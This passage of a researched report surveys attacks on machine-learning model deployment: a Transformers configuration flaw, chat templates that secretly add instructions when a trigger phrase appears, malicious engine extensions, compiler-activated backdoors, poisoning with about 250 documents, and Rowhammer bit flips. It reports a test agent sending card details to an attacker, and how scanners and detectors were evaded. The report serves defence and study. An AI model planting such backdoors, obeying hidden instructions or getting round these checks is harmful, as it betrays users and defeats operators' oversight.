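This attack depends on a server that accepts uploads from the attacker. Placing the same file in a public repository would probably achieve much less, because the leaked memory would end up on the victim's own disk, and somebody would still have to send it out.

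### A configuration file that ran code

Transformers is Hugging Face's widely used library for loading models. Some models need their own Python code, so the library has a setting, `trust_remote_code`, that controls whether it may run code from a model's repository. The setting is off by default, and many organisations forbid staff to turn it on. CVE-2026-4372, a vulnerability in Transformers, let a model's configuration file run code even when the setting was off.

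When the library loaded a model's configuration file, it copied every entry into its own internal settings, including settings that only the library should have controlled. One of these settings selected the routine for attention, the operation that combines information from different positions in a text. Since March 2025 the library had been able to download faster versions of that routine from Hugging Face. It then imported the downloaded Python package, which ran code in it. An attacker could therefore publish an ordinary-looking model whose configuration pointed to a malicious package.

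The developers had anticipated part of the danger. The library removed the internal entry when it saved a configuration, and when it loaded one, it replaced the public version of the setting with the user's own choice. But it did not remove the internal entry from configurations it loaded, including those written by strangers.

GCVE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) shows that the bug-reporting platform huntr issued the official record on 24 May 2026. GitLab's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists all versions before 5.3.0 as vulnerable. Pluto Security, the company that found the flaw, gives a narrower range in *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise*. It lists only versions from 4.56.0, released in August 2025, up to 5.2.x, and only with the optional `kernels` package. This range is more convincing because Pluto Security identifies the change that introduced the vulnerable code.

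Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions between August 2025 and the fix in March 2026. Far fewer people were at risk, because automated systems download the same library repeatedly and the attack also required the `kernels` package, which had only about 1.7 million downloads in that period. Pluto Security argues that this requirement concentrated the risk instead of reducing it, since the package is common on valuable GPU servers. The exposed servers may have been more valuable, but there were still far fewer of them. A victim also had to load a malicious model, and Pluto Security reports no attack that used the flaw.

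Version 5.3.0 blocks the internal entry. It also requires users to turn on `trust_remote_code` before the library loads such packages from outside an official collection. Nearly three months later, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

Other libraries have had similar failures. In April 2025, PyTorch's developers disclosed that a crafted file could run code even in the loading mode meant to accept only weights. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports six such flaws in Keras and Skops, two libraries that advertise safer ways to load complete models.

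Both libraries describe models in JSON, which cannot call a function by itself. But a program can read a function's name from a JSON file and call that function. Keras did this when it rebuilt a model's layers, so a file could name a Python function that starts other programs in place of a layer. The developers responded by restricting files mostly to Keras's own functions. Digregorio and colleagues then found that one of those functions could turn off Keras's safe mode, and that Keras ignored the mode without warning when it loaded an older file format. Google's security team replied that it would no longer treat the mode "as a security boundary", but Keras's developers fixed the problem.

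### Programs that arrange the prompt

A chat model learns from conversations in a fixed layout, with special tokens that mark who is speaking. A chat template is a small program that puts each new conversation into that layout. If the operator's instruction is "answer briefly" and the user asks for the capital of Peru, the template joins the two into one text, labels each part and marks where the answer should start. The engine runs the template on every request.

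Most templates are written in Jinja, a language that web developers use to fill in pages. Unless the engine confines it to a sandbox, a template can call Python functions and run any program. In 2024, `llama_cpp_python`, a package for running GGUF models, had this flaw (CVE-2024-34359). The Hacker News reports a severity score of 9.7 for it and says vLLM's developers fixed a less severe template flaw in late 2025.

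In April 2026 CERT/CC disclosed the same mistake in SGLang, as CVE-2026-5760, in a function that ranks documents by relevance to a query. If an operator loaded a malicious GGUF file, the attacker's code ran when anyone used that function. CERT/CC received no reply from the developers, but nine days after the disclosure the developers accepted a fix that puts the template in a sandbox. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists 0.5.11 as the first fixed version.

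A sandbox stops a template from running programs on the computer, but the template can still change what the model reads. Fogel and colleagues built templates that add a hidden instruction whenever the user's message contains a chosen phrase. If *T*(*m*) is the text that the original template makes from a conversation *m*, the altered template produces

*T*′(*m*) = hidden instruction + *T*(*m*), if the latest user message contains the phrase

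*T*′(*m*) = *T*(*m*), otherwise.

The change takes fewer than ten lines and does not alter the weights. The result resembles a backdoor in the weights, but the attacker needs neither training data nor knowledge of how the model works.

In the main experiment, the phrase was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction told the model to give plausible but wrong answers. Fogel and colleagues asked 18 models 500 factual questions each, with and without the phrase, using both the original and the altered template. Average accuracy was 90% with the original template. Adding only the phrase or only the altered template barely changed this, but adding both reduced it to 15%. When asked what Tesla's father had wanted him to become, one model answered a doctor, though the correct answer was a priest. Tests of three of the models on four engines, including Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, gave similar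 results, since each engine runs the template in the file.

The attack also worked on agents, which are models that use software tools. In one test, an agent was buying two items from a mock online shop. When the payment form appeared, the altered template added an instruction to send the card details to the attacker. The agent did so in all four trials and then completed the purchase normally. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, the attack succeeded in 61% of cases with Mistral-8B and 69% with GPT-OSS-20B, but only 19% with Qwen3-8B. Most of the failed attacks on Qwen failed because the model either concentrated on the user's task or ran out of room for its reasoning before it acted, so the lower rate is not evidence of better judgement.

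These results mainly show that models follow instructions in the place reserved for the operator. A model that obeyed those instructions less often would be harder to attack this way, but also less useful. In a second set of agent tasks, one defence reduced the attack's success rate with Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but left the model unable to complete any ordinary task.

*BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a template that puts the whole rule into the prompt of every conversation, for example an instruction to give a sentence a certain label if it contains the word "cf". The model then has to notice the word. The paper reports success rates of up to 100% in tests on nine models. An operator can find the rule by inspecting any full prompt, whereas with Fogel and colleagues' template the prompt looks normal until somebody uses the trigger phrase.

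Neither group tested a robot, but a robot model that receives its instructions through a chat template could presumably be given an altered task in the same way. OpenVLA and similar models need only a short, fixed prompt layout, which a developer could write into the robot's software instead of taking it from the model file.

### Malicious files in public repositories

Attackers publish harmful models. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting Ecosystems* (2026) cites a monitoring project, MalHug, that found 91 malicious models and 9 malicious dataset scripts on Hugging Face. Digregorio and colleagues cite a much larger count from Protect AI, a company that scans the repository and had found 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models by April 2025. The larger count is a poor measure of how many attackers there are, because a file can be suspicious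 for using pickle in an unusual way, even if nobody meant harm.

A malicious model can spread quickly. In 2026 a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter reached the top of the site's trending list and recorded about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, according to Pluto Security. It contained a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Victims had to start a script themselves, so there were probably far fewer infected computers than downloads.

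### What a safe format, a scan and a signature establish

Hugging Face introduced the safetensors format in 2022 to replace pickle for storing weights. A safetensors file has a short header that describes the tensors, followed by their values, and nothing in it can call a function. Loading weights from such a file should therefore not run an attacker's code unless the loader has a flaw, as Ollama's did. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting Ecosystems* reports that only 6.6% of models use safetensors. That figure counts models rather than downloads, so it does not measure how often people load weights in riskier formats.

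Safetensors also covers only the weights, so a model that uses it can still come with a malicious configuration file or chat template. The CVE-2026-4372 attack used the configuration file, so storing the weights in safetensors would not have prevented it.

A safe format also doesn't show that the weights behave well. Suppose someone alters a robot model so that the arm drops whatever it is holding when a yellow sticker comes into view. The altered file can have the same set of tensors as the original, with the same dimensions and number types. A loader can check all of these, but the checks would miss the change because a weight of 0.31 is as valid as one of 0.13. The effect appears only when the engine runs the model on an input, which a check of the file's layout doesn't do.

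Scanners look for known signs of danger, so a harmful file can pass if it shows none of them. Hugging Face checks uploads for malware, suspicious pickle instructions and leaked passwords, and also uses scanners from Protect AI and JFrog. Digregorio and colleagues showed that an attacker could distribute files exploiting the new flaws they had found in Keras and Skops without the scanners detecting them. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several models with altered templates. These passed too, and the researchers then removed them. The scanners treated the templates as ordinary text, and the templates contained no forbidden operations. Wang and colleagues had a language model judge templates, but it caught only a small fraction of the malicious ones.

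Comparing a template with the one the original developer published is more promising, because a hidden instruction shows up as added lines. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that does this, but warn that it would raise many false alarms because many organisations change their templates for legitimate reasons. They also propose scanning for templates that search a user's message for a phrase and then add an instruction. Such a scan would have caught their own examples, though an attacker could disguise the phrase. Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 different templates among the 1.8 million GGUF files, so a repository's staff could also read them all and then check new ones as they arrive.

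A publisher computes a digital signature from a file's contents and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. The check would detect a template that a stranger had replaced in a signed file, but it would not show that the publisher was honest or that the model was harmless. GGUF files on public repositories generally have no signatures, according to Fogel and colleagues. Conversion also makes signing harder, because converting a file to lower precision changes its contents, so the original developer's signature no longer matches. The person who converts it can sign the new file, but users then have to trust that person or repeat the conversion themselves.

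Since each of these checks can miss something, Pluto Security recommends loading models in an isolated container without passwords, access keys or outgoing network connections. Malicious code in the file would then have little to steal and no way to send it out. The container would not stop a hidden instruction or altered weights from causing a wrong answer or movement, because the system has to use the model's outputs outside the container.

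## Can a compromised engine make untouched weights misbehave?

A system can produce an attacker's output even when its model file passes every available check. The engine does every calculation between input and output, so anyone who controls one of these calculations can change the output without changing the weights.

Suppose a model gives two options logits of 2.0 and 1.0, which correspond to probabilities of 73% and 27%. If the engine adds 5 to the second logit before it calculates the probabilities, the second option's probability rises to 98%, even though the model file is still identical to the one its publisher signed.

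In OpenVLA, the options include movement bins, and in the earlier example bin 192 moved the gripper about 1.0 cm sideways. An engine that added enough to the logit of bin 255 would move it 2.0 cm instead. The bins would still limit each command to 2 cm. A flow-matching model has no action logits, but its engine could change the numbers in a chunk directly.

### A malicious extension

An attacker with remote code execution could make such changes by rewriting the engine, but a malicious extension can also make them. Engine developers cannot write fast code for every kind of processor, so they let other companies and programmers add their own as extensions. These extensions work directly on the tensors in memory for speed.

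In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built a malicious extension called AiSpy. They tested it in ONNX Runtime, which can train models as well as run them, and in TensorRT, NVIDIA's engine for its own GPUs. What an extension can reach depends on the framework. It can reach the most during training, when the software computes gradients, the numbers that determine how to adjust each weight.

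| Framework | What an extension can read and change |
|---|---|
| ONNX Runtime (training) | Weights and gradients, just before each adjustment of the weights |
| PyTorch | Similar data, but only through documented attachment points |
| TensorRT (inference) | It reads the inputs declared for its own operation and writes that operation's output |

AiSpy repeatedly reads the tensors it can reach, checks them for a condition the attacker has chosen, and changes something only if the condition holds. It doesn't open network connections or start other programs, because security software often monitors both.

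In the inference-time attack, the condition is a trigger in the input, such as a small square or checkerboard in a picture. A tiny neural network inside the extension detects it. Rahaman and colleagues trained this detector on only 50 examples of the trigger. It recognised 96–98% of pictures that contained the trigger and raised false alarms on 1–3% of the others. When it detects the trigger, the extension raises the logit of the attacker's chosen answer. One version also lowers all the other logits, which widens the gap by 30 and multiplies the odds of the chosen answer by about ten trillion, so the model's original logits hardly affect the result.

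The attack made an image classifier give the chosen answer for 94.3% of pictures with the trigger in TensorRT and 100% in ONNX Runtime. Another version targets a kind of picture, such as pictures of green cars, and needs no artificial trigger. It redirected at least 98.8% of the targeted pictures in every test, while accuracy on other pictures fell by less than one percentage point.

The attack left the weights unchanged. In ONNX Runtime, it added roughly 2 to 5 milliseconds per input. OpenVLA takes about 167 milliseconds to compute an action, so a similar delay would slow it by 1–3%, which an operator would probably not notice.

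### What AiSpy can do during training

AiSpy also has a training-time attack, which does change the weights. An attacker first poisons the victim's training data by adding a manipulated picture with a faint signal that the extension can recognise. The extension then feeds the picture to the model repeatedly and increases its effect on the weights.

With a single poisoned picture, the resulting backdoor worked about 97% of the time on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Without the extension, it worked at most 3% of the time. The paper's introduction also gives a figure of over 97% for two other collections, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but its results for those are 92–96%. This backdoor remains in the weights even if the operator later replaces the engine, whereas the inference-time attack ends once the operator removes the extension.

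The extension can also leak information. In one experiment, it hid a language model's training settings in the finished weights, spreading each bit over 1,024 weights. Someone with the right key recovered the settings without error in all 57 runs. These settings are valuable because finding good ones can take weeks of GPU time.

A different version leaked data during inference. It was disguised as a standard operation and copied 384 kilobytes of intermediate results to the computer's main memory on each run, without changing the model's output. An attacker would still need a way to get the data out of that computer.

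### Why scanners missed it, and what the attack assumes

Rahaman and colleagues ran five malware scanners on the extension. ClamAV and LOKI reported nothing. CAPA, Malcat and YARA reported only features that harmless programs also have, such as the ability to search for files. However, none of the scanners' public rules describe malicious engine extensions, so scanners with suitable rules might still recognise one.

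Tools that detect backdoors from a model's responses did little better. STRIP caught 18–27% of the manipulated inputs and raised false alarms on about 10% of normal ones. BBCaL's results were close to guessing. The researchers also recorded 300 runs, half of them under attack, and trained a detector on the timing and activity of each layer. It was right 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

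The attack depends on someone installing the extension. An attacker could publish a package with a name similar to a popular one, or take over a legitimate package, as TeamPCP did with LiteLLM. A signature would identify the package's publisher, and protected hardware can confirm which software is running, but neither limits what an approved extension does to tensors. Operators can still inspect extension files and startup code, which the paper describes as a workable defence. They can also turn off extension interfaces they don't use.

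The attacker also has to know what the model's outputs mean, since raising the logit of option 7 helps only if option 7 is the answer the attacker wants. For a published model such as OpenVLA, this information is public. The researchers tested the inference-time attack only on image classifiers running on their own computers. Nothing suggests that it would fail on a robot model, but no one has shown it working on one.

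### Compilers that activate a backdoor

An honest engine can also make a model misbehave if the attacker has prepared the weights for it. Before deployment, operators often use a compiler to translate a model into a faster program for a particular processor. The compiler combines and reorders calculations. For example, it might replace

((0.1*x* + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1 with 0.1*x* + 0.2

The two are mathematically equal, but a computer stores a limited number of digits and rounds after each step. Using fewer steps changes the rounding, so the results can differ slightly.

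In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in three unmodified compilers: PyTorch's own, TVM and the one in ONNX Runtime. Compilation always changed the models' outputs, though by less than one millionth, and it did not change any of their decisions on 100 randomly chosen test inputs.

The researchers then built models in which such a small change matters. Neural networks contain functions that output zero until their input passes a threshold. Suppose the trigger produces an internal value of 1.0000000 in the original model and 1.0000004 in the compiled one. If the attacker sets the threshold between these values, the function outputs zero in the original model and a tiny positive number in the compiled one. The attacker trains the later layers to turn this signal into a chosen answer.

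Chen and colleagues tested six image classifiers with the three compilers, on both an ordinary processor and a GPU. Before compilation, the trigger produced the attacker's answer about as often as random guessing would. After compilation, it did so 96.6–100% of the time. On pictures without the trigger, the original and compiled models gave the same answer at least 99.9% of the time. Four backdoor detectors found nothing unusual in the original models. The attack also worked on language models that classify text.

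An attacker can target one combination of compiler and processor. One model gave the attacker's chosen answer for 99.8% of triggered pictures when PyTorch's compiler prepared it for a GPU, but for only about 11% in the other five combinations, which is close to chance for ten classes. A company that tested this model on a CPU and deployed it on a GPU would miss the backdoor. Testing the compiled version is harder because compilers usually remove functions that some backdoor detectors need.

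The attacker designed these weights from the start, so they are "untouched" only in the sense that nobody altered them after publication. A malicious compiler could add the behaviour itself, without specially prepared weights. *ImpNet* (2022) had already described backdoors in compiled networks. Some models also have backdoors that activate when somebody converts the weights to lower precision, a routine step in preparing GGUF files.

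Chen and colleagues also searched 100 popular models from Hugging Face for triggers that nobody had planted, and found them in 31. These triggers were inputs for which a model's two highest logits were almost equal, so a tiny rounding difference could change which one is higher. An attacker might exploit such a near-tie, but could choose only between answers that were already about equally likely.

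### Why two honest engines can disagree

An operator can check for altered outputs by rerunning some requests on a trusted engine with the same weights. However, a difference between the results doesn't prove tampering, because uncompromised engines also produce slightly different results.

One reason is that the order of additions affects rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the second 4. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real engines keep more digits, but they add thousands of numbers in each layer.

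Batching can change the order in which a GPU adds numbers. The GPU divides long sums into parts that it calculates in parallel, and the division can depend on how many requests the engine is processing together. The same question may therefore produce slightly different logits on a quiet server and a busy one.

*LLM-42* (2026) reports that the difference rarely changes the chosen token, but that the texts can diverge after the first change, because the model bases each new token on the earlier ones. If one engine begins an answer with "Yes" and another with "Certainly", comparing the rest word by word reveals little.

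Engines can avoid this by always adding numbers in the same order, however many requests they process together. vLLM and SGLang now support this, but it reduces how much work the GPU can do in parallel. *LLM-42* proposes a method with less overhead, in which the engine generates text at normal speed, checks it with a consistent calculation and goes back if the two disagree.

If the calculations are completely repeatable, the operator only has to check whether two outputs are identical. *EigenAI* (2026) takes this approach in a system where others can rerun a model's work and dispute the result, so even a one-bit difference could make an honest provider look dishonest.

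### Checking outputs on a trusted engine

When exact repetition isn't practical, the operator can compare probabilities. The trusted engine reads the text that the suspect engine produced and calculates how likely each token was, given the tokens before it. An early difference then doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison.

The operator also needs to know how much variation is normal. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measures how token probabilities vary across repeated runs, including runs that produce the same tokens. An operator could use such measurements to decide how large a difference to investigate.

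Random sampling complicates the comparison. An uncompromised engine will choose an option that has a 27% probability about once in four attempts, so seeing that option once is not suspicious. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) solves this by giving both engines the same random seed, the starting value that determines their random choices.

In the two-option example, suppose the sampler draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks the first option if the number is below 0.7311. Rounding might move this limit to 0.7312 on another uncompromised engine, so the two engines would pick different options on about one draw in 10,000. A compromised engine that adds 5 to the second logit moves the limit to about 0.018, so its pick would differ from the uncompromised engine's on 71% of draws.

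Karvonen and colleagues tested whether their method could detect an engine that secretly used weights reduced to 4-bit precision, which a provider might do to save money. Within 300 output tokens, the method achieved an AUC above 0.999, where guessing would score 0.5. This means it would rate a random 4-bit sample as more suspicious than a random honest one more than 99.9% of the time. The share of cheating providers it catches in practice also depends on how many false alarms the operator accepts.

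Another method, *TOPLOC* (2025), has the provider record a compact summary of the model's intermediate results. A checker recalculates those results and compares them with the summary, allowing for normal rounding differences. This takes much less time than the original inference. But checking only the intermediate results could miss AiSpy's inference-time attack, which changes the logits after the model calculates them.

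Reduced precision is also easier to detect than a backdoor, because it affects every token. AiSpy changes the output only when it recognises the trigger. Suppose one robot command in 10,000 involves the trigger and the operator rechecks a random 1% of commands. On average, the operator would recheck an altered command once every million commands. At OpenVLA's six commands a second, a million commands would take about 46 hours, and the robot would carry out around 100 altered ones in that time.

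Rechecking more commands would find the problem sooner. The attacker could respond by intervening only when two options are almost tied, because the result would look like rounding, but this would greatly limit the attacker's choice. In a robot model, the tied options would probably often be neighbouring bins, which differ by only 0.16 mm in the earlier example.

The trusted engine has to be independent of the suspect one. If both load the same malicious extension, they can produce the same wrong answer. A hidden instruction in a chat template would also affect both engines if they used the same model file. To find a compiler backdoor, the operator should compare the compiled model with the original, because the trigger works only in the compiled one. Comparing outputs would not reveal the version of AiSpy that copies data without changing the output.

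For a flow-matching robot, the operator would also have to save the random numbers from which each chunk started. Otherwise two uncompromised engines could produce different movements for the same picture. A check that finishes after the arm has moved can only help prevent the next mistake. To stop an altered command in time, a second engine has to calculate every action alongside the first, which roughly doubles the computing power the robot needs.

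## How can an attacker change the weights, and how small a change is enough?

Checking outputs against a trusted engine doesn't reveal that an attacker has changed the weights, because both engines compute the same wrong answer. An attacker can influence the weights during training by planting examples in the training data, which may require only a website. Editing or replacing finished weights requires write access to the model file. Flipping bits in memory while the model runs usually requires running a program on the same computer.

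### Poisoned training data

Training adjusts the weights until the model's outputs resemble the examples it sees, so anyone who supplies some of those examples influences the weights. Deliberately supplying harmful examples is called data poisoning. The aim is often a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Ordinary tests don't contain the trigger, so the model passes them.

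Language model developers take much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%, to poison a model. A model with 13 billion weights might train on 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is 260 million tokens, roughly the length of 2,000 novels. Larger models would then be harder to poison, because they train on more text.

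Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens of text per weight, so the largest of these got over 20 times as much text as the smallest. The other half, all with 600 million or 2 billion weights, were trained on about 10 or 40 tokens per weight. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set.

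Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. This taught the model to write gibberish after the trigger. The behaviour is fairly harmless, but the researchers could measure it without further training. They used perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 50 means that each token is about as hard to guess as one of 50 equally likely options. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

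With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, but the attack failed with 100 documents. The larger models' extra clean text did not weaken the attack, even though the 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens, made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016% of the largest model's.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor. They further trained Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the training data from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success depended almost entirely on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Phrases that looked similar to the trigger did not make the model change language.

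The 250 figure may not apply to more useful backdoors. Writing gibberish is simple, and a more complex behaviour, such as hiding a subtle flaw in computer code, might take many more examples. The largest model in the study was also small by current standards. Developers usually train a model further after this first stage, and Souly and colleagues found that at least 1,700 further training steps on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor. How quickly it faded depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they tested only three cases and drew no general rule.

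The attacker's pages also have to get into the training set. A developer's filters could easily recognise pages of random tokens, but a page that switches from English to German looks much more normal.

These experiments involved only text, so they don't show whether 250 poisoned examples would be enough to teach a robot model to drop things. In a robot's training data, a poisoned example would be a demonstration, such as a recording in which a yellow sticker is visible and the gripper opens in mid-air. OpenVLA was trained on 970,000 demonstrations, so 250 would be about 0.026% of them. Recording demonstrations takes a robot and an operator, so a developer can probably trace them to their source more easily than web pages.

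### Editing or replacing finished weights

An attacker who can write to a finished model file can train the model a little further on their own examples and replace the original with the result, without having to influence the original training. Souly and colleagues further trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which normally refuses harmful requests, on ordinary instructions, harmful requests with refusals, and harmful requests that ended in a trigger and received a full answer. The resulting model complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present and still refused them otherwise. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data.

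A stranger could upload such a model to a public repository as a routine conversion of the original, which usually carries no signature.

An attacker can also edit individual weights without any training. This is simplest in the last layer, where each token has its own row of weights. The token's logit is the sum of these weights, each multiplied by the corresponding internal value of the model. *TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026) gives the logits that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produces when about to name the first president of the United States. "George" has a logit of about 26.4 and "John" about 17.4, a gap of 9, which makes "George" roughly 8,100 times as likely as "John".

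To make the model answer "John Adams", an attacker has to close this gap. If one of the internal values is 3, adding 3.1 to the weight that connects it to "John" raises that logit by 9.3, which is enough. But the internal value may also be large in unrelated sentences, so the model might start writing "John" where it makes no sense. This makes changing a single answer much harder than making the model wrong in general.

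In *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) changed single bits in GGUF files. Changes in the header or settings reduced accuracy to zero, presumably because the engine could no longer load the model properly. After changes in the weights, the model still answered, but often with factual errors or harmful content. Their "remote" attack flips a chosen bit in 31.7 seconds, but the attacker must first gain access to the victim's computer and run a program there. Someone with that much access could often replace the whole file.

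### What one flipped bit does to a number

A computer stores each weight as a row of binary digits. In the common 16-bit floating-point format, the first bit is the sign *s*, the next five are the exponent *e* and the last ten are the mantissa *m*. For most numbers, the value is

(−1)ˢ × 2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *m*/1024)

The exponent sets the number's scale, and the mantissa sets its exact value within that scale. For 0.5, the exponent bits are 01110, which is binary for 14, and the mantissa is zero. This gives 2⁻¹ × 1 = 0.5. Flipping the first exponent bit gives 11110, or 30, and the value becomes 2¹⁵ = 32,768. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) uses this example to show how much the position of the flipped bit matters.

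| Bit flipped in 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.500488 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | 32,768 |

Most weights in a trained model are smaller than 1, so their highest exponent bit is 0. Changing that bit to 1 typically multiplies the weight by 65,536. For a weight of 0.5 with an input of 0.2, the contribution to the layer's sum rises from 0.1 to about 6,554, far larger than the other terms. The error then spreads through every later layer.

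A bit flip has different effects in other number formats. Many language models use bfloat16, which has eight exponent bits and can hold much larger numbers. In this format, the same flip turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, and the next calculations may overflow and stop the program with an error. An 8-bit integer can only hold values from −128 to 127, so the worst flip might turn 3 into −125. An attacker usually needs more flips to damage a model that uses 8-bit integers.

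### Flipping bits in a GPU's memory

Rowhammer is a way of flipping bits in memory that the attacker has no permission to write to. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charges leak, so the chip refreshes every row, typically every few hundredths of a second, to restore them. Each time a program reads a row, it slightly disturbs the charges in neighbouring rows. If a program reads one row often enough before the next refresh, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose so much charge that its bit flips. The attacker reads only their own data, which is allowed, but the flipped bit may be in someone else's.

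Manufacturers have known about Rowhammer since 2014. Newer memory chips track the rows that programs read most often and refresh the neighbouring rows early. But the chips can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers read many decoy rows as well.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to flip bits in the memory of a separate graphics card. They attacked an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of memory. Its memory appeared to track 16 rows in each bank (a section of a memory chip), and the attack caused flips when it used more rows than that. A flip took at least 12,300 reads of one row within a refresh period. The researchers found only eight bits they could flip across four banks.

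Those few bits were enough to ruin an image classifier. The researchers tested five classifiers with 16-bit weights and used four of the flips, all of which changed a 0 to a 1. For each model and flip, they made 50 attempts, moving the weights in memory each time so that the flip hit a different weight, and reported the most damaging attempt.

Two of the flips hit the highest exponent bit. They reduced the models' average top-1 accuracy, the share of pictures for which the first answer is correct, from 71% to about 0.1%. Random guessing among the test's 1,000 categories would also give 0.1%. ResNet50, the most accurate model, fell from 80% to 0.02% with one flip and 0.08% with the other. The other two flips hit mantissa bits and lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points even in the worst attempt.

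Reporting the worst of 50 attempts favours the attacker, but fewer were enough. With one of the exponent flips, the models had lost over 99% of their accuracy on average after eight attempts. All 50 attempts took about half an hour per model.

The attacker didn't need to know the weights, because almost any exponent flip of this kind could do serious damage. But they had to run a program on the same GPU as the victim, with error correction turned off. The victim also used a memory manager that immediately reuses freed memory, which let the attacker place the weights in a memory cell they could flip. Lin and colleagues found no flips on two other NVIDIA cards, an A100 and an RTX 3080.

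Later attacks found far more bits to flip. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, compare their own results on an A6000 with the figures from four earlier papers:

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte on an A6000 |
|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 |
| GeForge | 18 |
| GPUBreach | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | 758 |
| GPUThor | 114,488 |

Individual cards differ, so the table is not an exact comparison, but that variation is unlikely to explain most of a gap this large. Earlier attacks mostly read the decoy rows as often as the rows that cause the flips. GPUThor reads the rows that cause the flips much more often than the decoys, which it uses mainly when the memory is selecting which rows to protect. On an A5000, it produced over 377,000 flips per gigabyte, not far below the 550,000 reported for ordinary computer memory.

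The number of bits that can flip matters a great deal to an attacker who wants to change one particular bit of one weight. At 16 flips per gigabyte, only about one bit in 540 million can flip. At GPUThor's rate on the A6000, about one in 75,000 can, so the attacker has many more memory locations to steer the weight into.

An attacker can also use Rowhammer to gain general access to GPU memory. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the GPU's page tables, which record which parts of memory each program may use. On an A6000 with error correction off, this gave an ordinary program read and write access to all the GPU's memory, including other users' data. An attacker with this access could copy a model's weights or overwrite any of them without using Rowhammer again.

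Lin and colleagues also used this access to change a single branch instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library of matrix calculations, while it was in GPU memory. The accuracy of image classifiers that used the library fell from as much as 80% to 0%. The attack changed the inference engine, so the classifiers' weights remained intact. The researchers went on to gain full control of the host computer.

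### Choosing which bits to flip in a language model

GPUHammer flipped bits in the weights more or less at random. An attacker who knows the weights can instead calculate which bits would do the most damage if flipped, and several papers have demonstrated this for language models.

SBFA looks for a single bit that makes a model useless. It calculates each weight's gradient, which estimates how much the model's error would change if the weight changed slightly. It then computes

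score = |gradient| × largest change that one flip can cause

but considers only flips that keep the weight within the normal range of its layer. Suppose the gradient is 0.2, the weight is 0.5 and the layer's weights lie between −1 and 1. Changing the exponent to get 32,768 would break the rule. Flipping the sign changes the weight by 1, which gives a score of 0.2, while flipping the lowest mantissa bit gives only about 0.0001. The attack tests the highest-scoring flips on real questions and keeps the most damaging one.

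Guo and colleagues reduced seven language models with bfloat16 weights to 0% accuracy on two standard tests by flipping one bit in each model. The models had 1.7 to 14 billion weights. One of the tests was multiple-choice with four options, so guessing would give 25%, and Qwen3-8B had scored 70% on it. A score of zero suggests that the model had stopped giving valid answers. The researchers found 38 bits in Qwen3-8B that could each push it below the guessing level on this test. When they could change only 8-bit integer weights, one flip was enough in 11 of 14 cases.

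These results come from changing bits in software, and the attacker needs a full copy of the weights. An operator would also quickly notice a model that answers every question with nonsense, and this kind of failure gives the attacker little control.

Guo and colleagues tested TFL by trying to make three models give chosen wrong answers to two questions, about the first US president and the highest mountain. The attack repeatedly selects the bit flip that makes the wrong answer more likely without doing too much damage on unrelated test questions. It succeeded with 3 or 4 flips in Qwen3-8B, 7 in a DeepSeek model with 14 billion weights and 13 or 14 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

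Plausible answers took fewer flips to plant. In Qwen3-8B, one flip made the model answer the first question with William Henry Harrison, who was the ninth president. Making it answer "Sakiko" took 8 flips, and planting unrelated names for both the president and the mountain took 32.

Guo and colleagues' results suggest that the attack considerably damages other answers, though they describe the damage as minor. After the attack, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored only 36–37% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. The same model scored 61–67% after PrisonBreak, a different attack that used 50 flips, so its normal score is probably at least that high. A user who asked several factual questions might notice that something was wrong.

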